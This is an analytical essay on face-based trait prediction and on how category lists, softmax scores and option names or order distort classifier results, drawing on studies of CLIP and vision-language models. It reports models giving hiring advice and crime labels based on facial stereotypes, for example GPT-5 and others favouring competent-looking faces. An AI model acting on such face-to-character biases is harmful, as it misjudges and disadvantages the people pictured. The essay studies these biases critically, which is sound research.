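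The facial differences Wu and Zhang reported fit this explanation. On average, the criminals had a more curved upper lip and a narrower angle between the nose and the corners of the mouth. Critics replied that the network had learned to detect a smile, which flattens the lip and widens the mouth. Wu and Zhang answered that their Chinese students and colleagues saw no smiles in the typical non-criminal faces, which only looked "somewhat more relaxed". This does little to support their case, because people often try to look relaxed in photos for professional websites, such as a law firm's.

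To check whether the network had simply memorised the pictures, Wu and Zhang shuffled the labels at random and trained it again. Accuracy fell to 48 per cent, so it had not. But shuffling the labels also mixes up the two sources of photographs, so a network that had only learned to tell police pictures from company pictures would have failed the test in the same way. They also added visual noise to hide the traces of particular cameras, which lowered accuracy to 76.9 per cent at the highest noise level. This is some evidence that camera traces were not the whole explanation, but the noise would not have hidden an expression. They could not control for social class. About half of the non-criminals had university degrees, and Wu and Zhang guessed that accuracy would drop if the two groups were matched.

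A later study by Mahdi Hashemi and Margeret Hall reported 97 per cent accuracy but had worse confounds. According to Bowyer and colleagues, it compared 5,000 American mugshots with 5,000 faces from five other collections. Every mugshot was a scan of a printed photograph, made with one model of camera and saved in a format that keeps all the detail. The other pictures were taken directly of live people, with various cameras, and saved in a format that discards some detail. A network could therefore score well by recognising scanned prints. Gender would also have helped, because only 204 of the "criminals" were women, compared with 1,273 of the others. The article has since been retracted.

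American police take a mugshot when they arrest someone, whether or not that person has committed a crime. Rosa Parks and Martin Luther King had theirs taken. Bowyer and colleagues searched the documentation for the mugshot collection and did not find the words "criminal", "convicted" or "guilty".

They also argue that no algorithm of this kind could work. Five photographs of one man might show him before he has ever thought of crime, after he decides to commit one, after he commits it, in prison, and after his release. Someone has to decide which of these to label "criminal", and every choice has an odd implication, such as that a guilty verdict changes a man's face. The definition of crime also varies. Marijuana use is legal in some American states but a crime under federal law. *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 4)* asks whether the signers of the Declaration of Independence had criminal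 faces, since 41 of the 56 owned slaves.

These arguments are convincing against a general detector of criminals, but they don't rule out a weak correlation between faces and police records. A common cause would be enough to produce one. Poverty, for example, could affect both a man's skin and his chance of being arrested. We could learn something about poverty and policing from such a correlation, but very little about whether a given man has broken the law.

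### When the trait is rare

Even an accurate test is usually wrong about the people it flags if few people have the trait. Suppose a test is right about 90 per cent of people with a trait and 90 per cent of people without it, and that 1 per cent of the population has the trait. Among 10,000 people:

- 100 have the trait, and the test flags 90 of them
- 9,900 do not, and the test flags 990 of them

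So 1,080 people are flagged, and 90 of them have the trait:

0.9 × 0.01 / (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.99) = 0.009 / 0.108 ≈ 0.083

Of the people the test flags, 8 per cent have the trait. That figure would be 90 per cent if half the population had the trait. The share of people who have the trait is called the base rate, and ignoring it is called the base-rate fallacy.

Researchers often test classifiers on samples in which the trait is far more common than in the population. In Wu and Zhang's sample, 39 per cent of the men were labelled criminals. They reported that their network correctly flagged 89 per cent of these men and wrongly flagged 7 per cent of the others, so about nine in ten of the men it flagged were labelled criminals. For China as a whole, where they estimated the crime rate at 0.36 per cent, they calculated that a man flagged by the network would have only a 4.39 per cent chance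 of being a criminal. They offered this calculation to calm their critics, and said they strongly opposed any practical use of the method. Even 4.39 per cent is optimistic, because it assumes that the network would do as well on new faces as it did on two sets of photographs from different sources.

### Dating profiles and sexual orientation

In 2018 Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski published a study of sexual orientation that used photographs from a dating site. The study labelled users gay or straight by the sex of the partners they were looking for, as given in their profiles. Given one photograph each of a gay man and a straight man, the software picked out the gay man 81 per cent of the time. That figure applies to pairs in which half the men are gay, a much higher share than someone scanning a crowd would encounter.

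A dating profile is a fairly good record of orientation, since people write their own and have little reason to mislead. But its photographs reflect people's choices as well as their facial features. *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 4)* says that Wang and Kosinski named nose shape and chin width as clues for men, and baseball caps as a clue for lesbians. People choose whether to wear a cap, and they choose the make-up, angle and lighting of a dating photograph, often with a particular kind of partner in mind. Wang and Kosinski replied that the software still worked when they considered facial features alone, without grooming or clothes. But a photograph's angle can change the apparent shape of a nose or chin.

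In *A Replication Study* (2019), Leuner again found that machine-learning models could predict sexual orientation from pictures of faces, but wrote that nobody knows how people or machines do it. The replication makes luck a less likely explanation, but it doesn't show whether the software relies on bone structure or on how people present themselves. Finding that out would require photographs taken under conditions the researchers controlled. Leuner also gives Wu and Zhang's study as an example of pseudoscience.

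### Trustworthiness in old portraits

Lou Safra and three colleagues (2020) used software to rate how trustworthy people looked in European portraits painted between 1500 and 2000. The ratings rose over time, which the researchers took to suggest "an actual shift in social trust".

Safra and colleagues trained their algorithm to imitate people's ratings of computer-generated faces, using the positions of facial muscles, so its labels were based on impressions. Spanton and Guest object that looking trustworthy differs from behaving trustingly, since people can smile while in discomfort or to deceive. Safra and colleagues later stated in a note added to their online materials that the algorithm rates only perceived trustworthiness, but their published conclusion was about how people behaved.

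The algorithm was also poor at imitating people's impressions of faces. Its ratings of real faces had a correlation of 0.22 with people's ratings, which means they accounted for about 5 per cent of the variation in those ratings. All of the training faces were white, and most of the raters were present-day people from rich Western countries. People in Renaissance Europe may not have agreed with them about which faces looked trustworthy.

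The portraits also have confounds. Most people in the past could not afford one, so the sitters were mainly rich white men, and their portraits are weak evidence of how much the rest of the population trusted each other. A portrait also shows how a painter chose to present a client. If it became fashionable to paint people smiling, the ratings would rise without any change in trust. The link between the ratings and democratic values was also weak. It was not significant in one set of portraits, and in the other it disappeared after controlling for date.

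Spanton and Guest print one of the portraits that the algorithm rated as untrustworthy beside drawings from a 1902 guide to physiognomy. They call the algorithm physiognomy even if it reflects only perceptions, because it systematises a human bias. This goes a little too far, since they define physiognomy as predicting personality or behaviour, and a careful study of impressions need not do that. The label does fit what Safra and colleagues concluded from their ratings.

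### Kosinski's controlled photographs

The best reply to these criticisms is *Facial Recognition Technology and Human Raters Can Predict Political Orientation* (2024), co-written by one of the researchers whose work provoked them. Kosinski, Khambatta and Wang accept that earlier studies, including the one on sexual orientation, used photographs that people had chosen themselves, and that make-up, expression, head angle and image quality could all have affected the results. They set out to remove these influences.

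The researchers photographed students and others at a private American university. Participants all wore black T-shirts, took off their jewellery, shaved any facial hair and wiped their faces until no make-up came off. Hair ties and a headband held their hair back. They sat upright, breathed out slowly and relaxed their faces, and an assistant who didn't know the hypothesis picked the best picture.

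Political orientation came from five questions about how the participants voted and how liberal or conservative they considered themselves. The answers are only a record of the participants' politics, but they are close to the truth, since people know their own politics better than the police know who has broken the law. Face recognition software turned each picture into 256 numbers. For each of 591 people, a statistical model trained on the other 590 predicted the person's score from those numbers.

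The predictions correlated at 0.22 with people's actual scores after controlling for age, gender and ethnicity. Spanton and Guest call the same figure weak in the portrait study. Kosinski and colleagues compare it to how well job interviews predict success at work (0.20). In their sample, the face was about as informative about politics as age, gender and ethnicity together, though only gender mattered among those three.

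What this means for an individual is easier to see with two people. If both scores roughly follow a bell curve, the chance that the person with the more liberal prediction really is the more liberal of the two is

1/2 + arcsin(0.22)/π ≈ 0.57

Random guessing would be right half the time. The predictions reduced the typical error by only about 2 per cent compared with guessing the average for everyone.

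The result is still hard to dismiss, because when Kosinski and colleagues applied a version of the model to official photographs of 3,401 politicians in the United States, Britain and Canada, its predictions had a correlation of 0.13 with party. The one visible difference they found was that liberals tended to have smaller lower faces. They also suggest how faces and politics could be linked without people being born with a "conservative face". Other people may treat someone with a large jaw as dominant until he becomes dominant, genes or upbringing may affect both face and politics, and habits such as smoking may leave traces on the skin.

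Their claim about human judges is weaker. The paper's summary reports a correlation of 0.21 for human judges, nearly as good as the algorithm's. But a single rater did no better than chance (0.02), and 0.21 was the highest of 15 results. It came from averaging 11 raters on the 145 faces that had enough raters. The correlation was 0.16 with 12 raters and 0.02 with 13. Kosinski and colleagues say these later figures are unstable because they rest on fewer faces, but the same uncertainty applies to the 0.21 they chose to report.

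The participants were also young and mostly liberal. The study recorded ethnicity only as "Caucasian" or not, judged from the photographs. Results for the white participants alone were similar, so ethnicity in that crude sense can't explain the finding. Differences in ancestry or class among white students might explain some of it.

Kosinski and colleagues present their findings as a warning about privacy, and they want stricter rules on recording and processing images of faces. People can't change their jaws as easily as their hairstyles. Predictions too weak to establish any one person's politics can still be useful when made about millions of people, for example to decide who sees which political advertisement.

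This argument is sound, and anyone who says that faces carry no information about such traits now has to answer the controlled study. But the argument supports a narrower worry than the study's title might suggest. An advertiser loses little by being wrong about 43 pairs in 100. A police force or an employer that relied on the same score would misjudge many people, and would harm them even if the method did not work. A false label would be as dangerous as a true one in places where same-sex sexual activity is a crime. Datta and colleagues note that 66 countries criminalise it and that six UN members can punish it with death.

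### Language models and morphed faces

Newer systems judge character without being trained specifically to do so. In *Like humans, language models demonstrate face-to-character biases*, Lehr, Lothe and Banaji (2026) ran 13 experiments on vision-language models, with nearly 8,000 trials in total.

Most of the faces were computer-generated. Earlier researchers had asked people to rate many faces for competence or trustworthiness, worked out statistically which shapes and textures went with high ratings, then morphed ten base faces to strengthen or weaken those features. Lehr and colleagues paired versions of the same face that were two, four or six standard deviations apart, so some pairs looked nearly identical and others clearly different. On each trial a model had to choose one face from a pair, for example the more competent one. The order of the faces varied, and half the trials in the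 main experiments asked for the less competent or less trustworthy face.

Lehr and colleagues report how often the model made the "expected" choice, meaning the one that fits people's ratings. A score of 50 per cent means the model showed no consistent preference, and 100 per cent means it followed the stereotype every time. The expected choice is not a correct answer, because the faces do not belong to real people and neither version is more competent than the other. The paper calls the models' inferences "incorrect", but "baseless" would therefore be more accurate.

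OpenAI's GPT-4o made the expected choice in 87.8 per cent of trials about competence and 72.7 per cent of those about trustworthiness. It was more consistent when the faces differed more. In the trustworthiness trials, it made the expected choice 97 per cent of the time for the most different pairs and 53 per cent, no better than chance, for the most similar. The pattern also held for related words such as "lazy" and "sincere". When shown pairs of rhesus macaques, it chose the monkey that people had rated as nicer as the more trustworthy one 66 per cent of the time.

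#### Questions about crime and hiring

Lehr and colleagues asked GPT-4o which of two people was more likely to be a serial killer, to be arrested for human trafficking or to run a Ponzi scheme. It chose the less trustworthy-looking face in 68.7 per cent of trials, and in 91.1 per cent when the faces differed most. The researchers had first tested a larger set of questions and dropped those GPT-4o would not answer, so these figures apply only when it answers and do not measure how often it refuses.

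They also asked for advice on whom to hire as president of a large university, whose start-up to fund and who should manage a retirement portfolio. They put these questions, and the basic one about competence, to three more models.

| Model | Competence | Hiring and investment | Hiring and investment, most similar faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 75.2% | 48.3% |
| GPT-5 | 94.3% | 97.0% | 91.1% |
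| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 95.7% | 87.0% | 76.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 89.0% | 89.4% | 69.5% |

All three models that reason before answering followed the stereotype more closely than GPT-4o when giving advice, although Lehr and colleagues had thought that such models might override a known error. When the faces were so similar that GPT-4o's advice was no better than chance, GPT-5 still recommended the more competent-looking one nine times in ten. Lehr and colleagues did not ask the newer models about trustworthiness or crime, so the experiments don't show whether those models would have been worse there too.

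The models also seem more consistent than people. From earlier ratings of the same faces, Lehr and colleagues estimate that a person forced to choose would pick the expected face about 63 per cent of the time, compared with 88 per cent for GPT-4o. They warn that the comparison is rough. Part of the gap may arise because people disagree with each other, while a single model tends to repeat its answers. GPT-4o also exaggerated an average human tendency that few individuals follow so strictly. It rated the most extreme "competent" faces highest, whereas people often rated them lower than moderate ones.

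The effect would probably be smaller in real use, because the models had only two faces to go on and were instructed to rely on instinct if uncertain. A recruiter would normally also supply a CV, which might outweigh the face. But the faces that people rate as competent also tend to look more masculine, so a model that does not openly prefer men could still favour them by choosing faces that look competent.

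#### The same people with and without a beauty filter

In *Beauty and the Bias*, Gulati, D'Incà and colleagues (2025) tested seven open models on photographs of 462 real people, using both the original of each photograph and a version altered by a popular app's beauty filter. They asked 91 questions with two possible answers, such as whether the person was confident or insecure, and did not allow "can't tell" as an answer.

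On average, the filter significantly changed a model's answers to 86.2 per cent of the questions. In 94.8 per cent of the cases where the comparison applied, the models were more likely to attribute positive traits to the filtered faces. Because both pictures show the same person, that person's actual honesty or confidence can't explain the difference. The filtered pictures are therefore better evidence than the morphed faces that the models' judgements depend on the picture and not on the person, and this conclusion doesn't depend on whether faces in general carry information about character.

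### Personality types by popular vote

The two 2026 studies below explicitly set out to predict apparent personality, but they measured different things. Neither used a personality test taken by the people pictured.

*Perception or Prejudice* (Kang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 models on the Big Five, the most widely used personality traits in psychology: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. The models watched 1,104 clips of about fifteen seconds, each showing a person talking, and rated each trait on a five-point scale. A rating counted as correct if it matched the score from crowd workers, who had also seen only the clips. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, matched 64.1 per cent of the scores, while guessing would have matched 20 per cent.

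Kang and colleagues also asked the models what the person in the clip had done, for example when their expression briefly changed. They count a model as prejudiced on a clip if it got most of the ratings right but most of these questions wrong. Averaged over the models, this happened in 51 per cent of the clips with mostly correct ratings.

Asking a model to support its rating with details from the clip is a useful check on whether it processed the clip, but it doesn't distinguish perception from prejudice. A shop guard who distrusts a boy because of his hood can cite the hood as evidence. A model could likewise describe every gesture accurately and still repeat the crowd's stereotype about what such gestures mean. The crowd's scores still determine which rating counts as correct, however well a model supports its own.

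In *Knowing You at First Glance*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used the Myers-Briggs Type Indicator (MBTI), which divides people into sixteen types by combining four two-way choices, such as introversion or extraversion. They imagine a robot that forms an impression of a stranger before the conversation starts. The faces came from large collections with many pictures of celebrities. The labels came from the Personality Database, a website where users vote on the types of well-known people.

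Their system chose the most popular type for 26.4 per cent of the 216 people in the test. If all sixteen types were equally common, guessing would be right about 6 per cent of the time. The best ordinary face model they compared it with scored 22.2 per cent, which is 48 people against the new system's 57. The new system's score fell to 18.8 per cent when it judged from a single photograph instead of combining all the pictures of a person.

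Chen and colleagues state that their predictions reflect impressions, not intrinsic personality, and should not inform high-stakes decisions. But the labels probably reflect more than first impressions. Someone who votes on a film star's personality type has presumably seen her films and interviews, and may be voting on a character she played. The robot would learn which faces belong to people with a certain public reputation, then apply that to strangers who have no public reputation.

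### Refusing to name a trait but drawing it

The models that Datta and colleagues tested would often edit a face to look gay but refused to judge whether a person was gay. When shown two people and asked which was more likely to be gay, they refused more than 90 per cent of the time. To study the edits, the researchers took 1,002 computer-generated faces and asked for eight versions of each, one for each combination of four races with "gay" or "straight". In early trials the models added rainbow pins or a romantic partner, so the final instructions ruled out symbols and extra people.

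The researchers then trained separate classifiers to tell the edited pictures apart. These distinguished "gay" from "straight" versions 83 to 88 per cent of the time. On two random halves of the "gay" pictures, or of the "straight" ones, they scored close to 50 per cent, as expected by chance. Hair was a much stronger clue for female-looking faces than for male-looking ones, which fits an old stereotype about lesbians and short hair.

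The 88 per cent accuracy measures how consistently the image models depicted the two categories. The edits can be told apart because each model gives "gay" faces a fairly stable look. The accuracy is no evidence that sexual orientation shows in the face, because the pictures do not show real people.

Requests about crime met even less resistance. The models carried out more than 97 per cent of requests to make someone look as if they did or did not have a criminal record, or to turn them into the secretly guilty or innocent character in a thriller. Classifiers could tell the two kinds of picture apart 71 to 87 per cent of the time, even though one version of the request had forbidden mugshots, signs and numbers. (A user can also type "criminal" into the category list of a model like CLIP, which is a separate problem.)

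Refusing to infer a trait but agreeing to draw it is less contradictory than Datta and colleagues suggest, and a model could reasonably treat the two requests differently. Answering "Is this person gay?" requires a fact about the person that a photograph can't supply. To fulfill the request "Make this person look gay", a model has to depict what observers would take as signs of being gay, using the same conventions as an illustrator who accepted the job.

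The stronger objection is to how the models described the edited faces afterwards. Datta and colleagues gave the faces back to the models without saying how they had been edited, and asked for a short sketch of each person as a character in a novel. Across more than 28,000 sketches, jobs in fashion and theatre were more common for the "gay" versions, and sports such as football were more common for the "straight" ones. The request never mentioned sexual orientation, so the models had no question about it to refuse.

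## How the length and wording of a category list change the result

Anyone can add "thief" to the category list of a zero-shot classifier such as CLIP, and the classifier will rank it first for some photographs. The result depends on the photograph, the model and the other categories on the list.

### Scores that must add up to one

CLIP measures how similar a photograph is to each phrase on the list. The program multiplies each similarity by 100 to get a score, then turns the scores into shares with a formula called softmax:

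*p*ᵢ = e^(*s*ᵢ) / (e^(*s*₁) + e^(*s*₂) + … + e^(*s*ₖ))

Here *s*ᵢ is the score of option *i*, *k* is the number of options and e is about 2.718. The shares of the listed options always add up to one, so an option left off the list gets no share, and the share it would have had is split among the others.

Suppose a photograph of a boy scores 19 for "adult man", 20 for "thief" and 23 for "child".

| Option | Score | Share without "child" | Share with "child" |
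|---|---|---|---|
| Adult man | 19 | 26.9% | 1.7% |
| Thief | 20 | 73.1% | 4.7% |
| Child | 23 | not offered | 93.6% |

The photograph is the same in both columns, and so is the ratio of "thief" to "adult man", which is e^(20 − 19), or about 2.7. Adding a word to the category list changed the boy's result from probable thief to child.

Not every added word would have helped. If the third option had been "bicycle", with a score of 12, "thief" would have stayed at 73 per cent. If it had been "robber", also with a score of 20, "thief" would have dropped to 42 per cent, but the two crime words together would have received 84 per cent. The length of a list therefore matters less than whether it contains a better option or several versions of the same bad one.

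Softmax shares also don't reflect how well the options fit overall. Scores of 9 and 10 give the same shares as 19 and 20, so a picture that resembles neither phrase can still come out as 73 per cent "thief". That figure only measures how well "thief" fits compared with "adult man", not the chance that the person steals or even that he looks like someone who does.

### Crime and animal categories in OpenAI's tests

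In *Evaluating CLIP*, Agarwal, Krueger and colleagues at OpenAI (2021) use the term "class design" for decisions about which categories to offer a model and how to define them. They had CLIP sort 10,000 FairFace photographs into 21 categories. Fourteen of these each paired one of FairFace's seven races with one of its two genders. The other seven were "animal", "gorilla", "chimpanzee", "orangutan", "thief", "criminal" and "suspicious person".

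CLIP put 4.9 per cent of all the faces in one of the four animal categories, but about 14 per cent of the faces labelled Black. It put 16.5 per cent of the male faces and 9.8 per cent of the female ones in a crime category. It used both kinds of category more often for people under 20 than for older people.

The list had no category for children, so the researchers added "child" and ran the test again. The paper that introduced CLIP has the results by age. For people aged three and over, these are the percentages in a crime or animal category:

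| Age | Original list | With "child" added |
|---|---|---|
| 3–9 | 35.0 | 4.3 |
| 10–19 | 29.5 | 14.7 |
| 20–29 | 16.3 | 15.0 |
| 30–39 | 13.9 | 13.4 |
| 40–49 | 18.5 | 18.2 |
| 50–59 | 19.1 | 18.6 |
| 60–69 | 16.2 | 15.5 |
| Over 70 | 10.4 | 9.4 |

Adding the word "child" to the category list removed nearly nine tenths of the insulting labels given to children under ten. It removed only half of those given to teenagers, perhaps because neither "child" nor "man" describes a 16-year-old very well.

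Adding the new category barely changed the results for adults. They already had options that described them, such as "Indian woman", yet the model still labelled 9 to 19 per cent of them as criminals or animals. A missing category therefore explains most of the errors for small children but not those for adults, which must come partly from the model's own associations.

The available options may still have been weak matches. CLIP gave crime labels to 24.9 per cent of FairFace's white faces, the highest rate for any group, compared with 16.4 per cent of Black faces and 1.3 per cent of East Asian faces. One possible reason is that people who caption photographs seldom mention that someone is white, so CLIP would give "white man" a low score and another option would score higher. Zero-shot CLIP also matched the label "White" poorly when the list contained no insults.

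### "Criminal" and the amount of training data

In *On Hate Scaling Laws for Data-Swamps*, Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues (2023) tested whether such labels become rarer as models learn from more pictures, using CLIP-type models trained on LAION's captioned web images. They ran the models on 597 portraits from the Chicago Face Dataset, in which everyone wears the same grey T-shirt and a neutral expression. The sitters had consented, been paid and chosen their own race and gender labels from a few options.

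The category list consisted of OpenAI's seven crime and animal words plus "human being". A large model trained on 400 million images labelled 18.6 per cent of the portraits "human being", while the same design trained on 2 billion images gave that label to 9.4 per cent. With the larger training set, the share of Black men labelled "criminal" rose from 14 to 77.4 per cent, and that of Black women from 21.2 to 41.3 per cent. The model's accuracy on ImageNet also rose slightly.

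These percentages depend heavily on the list of categories. Birhane and colleagues also tested OpenAI's CLIP, which labelled only 13.4 per cent of the portraits "human being" and gave the other 87 per cent or so an insulting label. In OpenAI's test, which included fourteen ordinary descriptions, that share was below 20 per cent. The two tests used different faces, but that can hardly explain such a large gap. "Human being" was the only harmless option in Birhane and colleagues' test, and it is an odd caption for a portrait.

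A follow-up study, *The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling* (Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues, 2024), found that the effect of more data depended on the model. It added two smaller designs, which differ in the size of the patches they cut a picture into. The table shows the percentage of men labelled "criminal".

| Model | Training images | Black | Latino | White | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller, 32-pixel patches | 400 million | 99.5 | 98.1 | 89.3 | 88.9 |
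| | 2 billion | 79.6 | 51.0 | 33.3 | 9.6 |
| Smaller, 16-pixel patches | 400 million | 89.0 | 84.1 | 62.6 | 41.8 |
| | 2 billion | 49.5 | 38.5 | 26.9 | 9.6 |
| Larger | 400 million | 12.4 | 1.9 | 8.1 | 0.0 |
| | 2 billion | 77.4 | 71.2 | 61.3 | 28.9 |

More data made the label rarer in both smaller models and much more common in the larger one. (The larger model's first figure for Black men is a little lower than in the 2023 study, probably because the follow-up averaged two saved versions of that model.) The 2023 study had measured only the larger design. It also found that the share of sampled captions that software judged hateful rose from 0.298 to 0.344 per cent when the dataset grew. That increase can't explain the larger model's result by itself, since the smaller models learned from the same captions and improved.

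The other labels also change what the larger model's sudden shift toward "criminal" means. For Black men, "criminal" gained about 63 percentage points while "suspicious person" lost about 65 and "human being" gained one, so the model had mostly replaced one insulting label with another. A list with only one crime label would have shown hardly any change for them. White women did fare worse overall, because "human being" dropped by about 56 points for them and both crime labels rose.

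Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that one could easily reverse their results by choosing other labels, replacing "human being" with a synonym or testing different models. They add that details of training, such as the number of passes through the data, probably mattered too. They defend their results by saying that they used the standard settings throughout and found it hard to avoid a bad outcome.

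The differences between groups are more reliable, because everyone pictured wore the same clothes and was classified with the same list. Black men received the label "criminal" most often in all six rows. The paper also says that Latin faces always received it more often than white and Asian faces, but the fifth row contradicts this.

Even the order of the groups can change with the training data. Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues (2023), in *DATACOMP*, repeated OpenAI's test with two models of their own, running the crime words and the animal words as separate lists. They trained one model on filtered web images with blurred faces, and the other on a similar collection plus images from four other sources. These are the percentages of FairFace pictures that received a crime label:

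| FairFace label | OpenAI's CLIP | Filtered web images | With added sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 16.4 | 4.4 | 18.4 |
| White | 24.9 | 24.3 | 16.8 |
| Indian | 24.4 | 8.8 | 21.5 |
| Latino | 10.8 | 14.3 | 22.9 |
| Middle Eastern | 19.7 | 23.7 | 20.9 |
| Southeast Asian | 4.4 | 7.4 | 35.3 |
| East Asian | 1.3 | 8.6 | 30.9 |

White people fared worst with the first two models and best with the third. East Asians went from almost never being labelled criminals to being labelled criminals nearly a third of the time. Animal labels fell to 0.2 per cent or less for every group, so better data can apparently remove one kind of insulting label without removing another.

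The lists are only part of the cause, because models can also link people with crime when no list supplies the word. *Examining Gender and Racial Bias in Large Vision-Language Models* (2024) had four models describe matched pictures of Black and white people in free text. In one set, all four linked the Black man with crime or prison, and none linked the white woman with either. Three of the four also linked the white man with crime. For pictures of people in ski masks, one model called only the white man a criminal.

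### Why a short list flatters a system

Accuracy is easier to achieve when there are fewer ways to be wrong. With two equally common categories, guessing is right half the time, and with ten it is right a tenth of the time. A fair comparison asks how far a system got from guessing towards perfection:

(accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance)

Random guessing is right 50 per cent of the time with two categories and 10 per cent of the time with ten. A system that is right 60 per cent of the time therefore closes (0.6 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.20 of the gap between chance and perfect accuracy with two categories, but (0.6 − 0.1) / 0.9 ≈ 0.56 of it with ten. A seller could truthfully advertise the same accuracy for both systems. Cohen's kappa corrects for chance in the same way when measuring agreement between two annotators.

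When the categories aren't equally common, a system can do well by always naming the largest. Gadre and colleagues reported that their two models scored 86.4 and 76.5 per cent at recognising race in FairFace, with its seven groups reduced to white and non-white. If the seven groups were equal in size, a program that called every face non-white would be right six times in seven, or about 86 per cent of the time. The groups are only roughly equal, so the true figure will differ somewhat, but neither score is evidence of much skill.

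Longer lists also include more options that resemble the right one, and correcting for chance doesn't account for them. When OpenAI's researchers asked CLIP to identify celebrities, its accuracy fell from 59.2 per cent with 100 names to 43.3 per cent with 1,000. Chance accuracy was 1 per cent with 100 names and 0.1 per cent with 1,000, so correcting for it barely changes the drop, which happened because the longer list contained more people who look alike. Extending the list to 2,000 names lowered accuracy by only another 1.1 points.

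Adding one well-chosen option can lower accuracy more than adding 900 names. OpenAI's researchers also had CLIP describe pictures from surveillance cameras by choosing from at least six captions per picture, and it was right 91.8 per cent of the time. They then added a caption that was nearly right, such as one with a red car where the picture had a white one. Accuracy fell to 51.1 per cent, and CLIP chose the nearly right caption 40.7 per cent of the time. A test of a profiling system that offers "shopper" and "shoplifter" but leaves out "shopper putting her phone away" may overstate the system's accuracy in the same way.

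### Vision-language models told to choose anyway

Models that answer in text could reject a bad list, but researchers often tell them not to. Desai, Roy and Chakraborty (2026), in *How Reasoning Influences Intersectional Biases in Vision Language Models*, gave five open models 420 cropped FairFace photographs of adults, 30 for each combination of race and gender. The models had to choose one of 32 occupations, from "Engineer" to "Data Analyst", with "Criminal" at the end. The instructions included "Select a label despite the limited context."

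A cropped face is very poor evidence of a person's job, and FairFace does not record the jobs of the people pictured. The answers therefore show which stereotypes the models rely on. The models assigned "Homemaker" and "Social Worker" mostly to women, and "Business Owner" and "Criminal" mostly to men. One model's explanations gave a smile as the reason both for labeling a man an engineer and for labeling a woman a homemaker.

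The five models chose "criminal" only 8 times in about 2,100 answers, and 5 times when they also had to give reasons. Desai and colleagues treat the drop as a sign that asking for reasons softens the bias a little, but a difference of three answers is too small to support that.

One of these answers shows how a closed list can produce an accusation. A model labelled a man in a turban "Criminal" and explained that his clothes and expression "do not align with any of the other professions listed". It had also associated turbans with gangs, so the stereotype was there already. But according to its own explanation, it reached "Criminal" partly by elimination, as people do in a multiple-choice exam. (Such explanations are not always reliable, as Desai and colleagues point out.)

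They also report that the model labelled one person a teacher, a homemaker and a data analyst, and take this as a sign of inconsistency. That is a little harsh, because the model had been told to name three occupations.

### The names and order of the options

The name of an option can matter more than its definition. *Type-Safe Is Not Error-Free* (Sun, Shi and colleagues, 2026) studied models built to return one option from a list instead of free text. The decisions concerned invoices, security alerts and customer service, not faces. Each option had a name and a written definition, for example "yes" for "A human should inspect this run" and "no" for the opposite. The researchers then swapped the names, so that "yes" meant no human needed to inspect the run.

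After the category names were swapped between definitions, a model that followed the definitions would have chosen the other name, so its answer would have meant the same thing. One open model's answers changed meaning in 76.9 per cent of cases, but in only 6.5 per cent when the names were "0" and "1". For Jev, a commercial model, the figures were 32.5 and 2.1 per cent. Every answer was still on the list, so a check for invalid answers found no errors.

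If image models behave the same way, a shop that defines "suspicious person" as "someone hiding unpaid goods" may still get answers based on what the model associates with the words "suspicious person". Sun and colleagues recommend using neutral names and leaving the meaning to the definitions. This worked for yes-or-no questions, but on questions with three or more options, replacing the names with letters cut the open model's accuracy from 56.4 to 27.8 per cent.

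Earlier work on text suggests similar effects. *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning* (2023) cites a finding that the language model GPT-3 chose category names more often if they were common words. According to *Label Set Optimization via Activation Distribution Kurtosis for Zero-shot Classification* (2024), changing the order of two well-chosen labels could lower performance by more than 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

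The order of the options also affects how models answer questions about pictures. *Option Order and Labels in Jev-Style Visual Decisions* (Zhang, 2026) tested seven vision-language models that had to pick an option without reasoning first. Reversing the list changed 3.5 to 36 per cent of their answers on most sets of pictures, and 30 to 45 per cent on a set of difficult exam questions. Zhang also reports the results of *Same Evidence, Different Answer* (2026), an audit of 18 models that tried five kinds of reordering. Typically 24 to 50 per cent of answers changed, compared with 13.4 per cent for the best model.

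Zhang's pictures showed satellite views, pets and everyday scenes, but one result is also relevant to lists of races or genders. If the list order never changes, a model that favours a position also favours the category in that position. For satellite images, "annual crop" was always first and "pasture" always sixth. One model answered "annual crop" for 17.6 per cent of the pictures, though only about 10 per cent showed one, and "pasture" for 3.1 per cent, though 6.7 per cent did. If a list of races always began with "White", a model with the same preference would appear to over-identify people as white, and an auditor might look for the cause in its training data rather than in the order of the list.

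The usual remedy is to ask the question once for every rotation of the list, so that each option takes each position, and average the results. In Zhang's main tests this made the answers between 1.1 and 6.6 times less likely to change when the list was reversed. It takes more computing time, since a list of ten options needs ten runs. Accuracy usually rose slightly, but for the satellite model it fell from 57.3 to 54.5 per cent, because some of its correct answers had depended on its bias towards certain positions.

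Two other remedies need less computation than averaging, but each has a drawback. A program can sort the options alphabetically, which gives every user the same answer but leaves the model's preference for certain positions intact. It can instead ask about each option separately ("Is this option correct?"), so that order no longer matters. For most of the question sets, asking separately lowered accuracy by 1.4 to 5.8 points compared with averaging, and the loss grew with the number of options. Models seem to benefit from seeing the alternatives, which is also why a missing alternative misleads them.

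### "None of these", thresholds and refusals

Adding "none of these" doesn't fix a closed list in CLIP the way one would expect, because the program treats the new option as one more phrase to compare with the photograph. Hardly anyone captions a picture "none of these", so the phrase will probably score low even when it is true. If it scored 17 for the boy in the example, "thief" would still get 71 per cent.

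A better method is to give "none of these" a fixed score, which the other options must exceed to rank above it. If that score is 22 and "child" is not on the list, "none of these" gets 84 per cent and "thief" 11 per cent. When "child" is added, it comes first with 70 per cent. These are the desired results, but only because 22 happens to lie between the scores for "thief" (20) and "child" (23).

Choosing that number is no less arbitrary than choosing the categories. LAION's makers also had to choose a cut-off when they used CLIP to decide whether a caption matched its picture. They required a similarity of 0.30 for the smaller dataset, although they thought 0.28 or 0.29 was also fine in many cases. For the larger one they used 0.28. Birhane and colleagues found no clear reason for the change and suspect that it helped to make the dataset bigger. On the scale of the example, these cut-offs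 would be 30 and 28. Either would reject "thief" for the boy, but it would also reject "child".

#### What thresholds hide

Many systems instead report a label only if its share reaches a threshold. This is the wrong protection against a missing category. A threshold of 70 per cent would still label the boy a "thief", because that label's share is 73 per cent. Thresholds work better when the right answer is on the list but the model gives it a low share.

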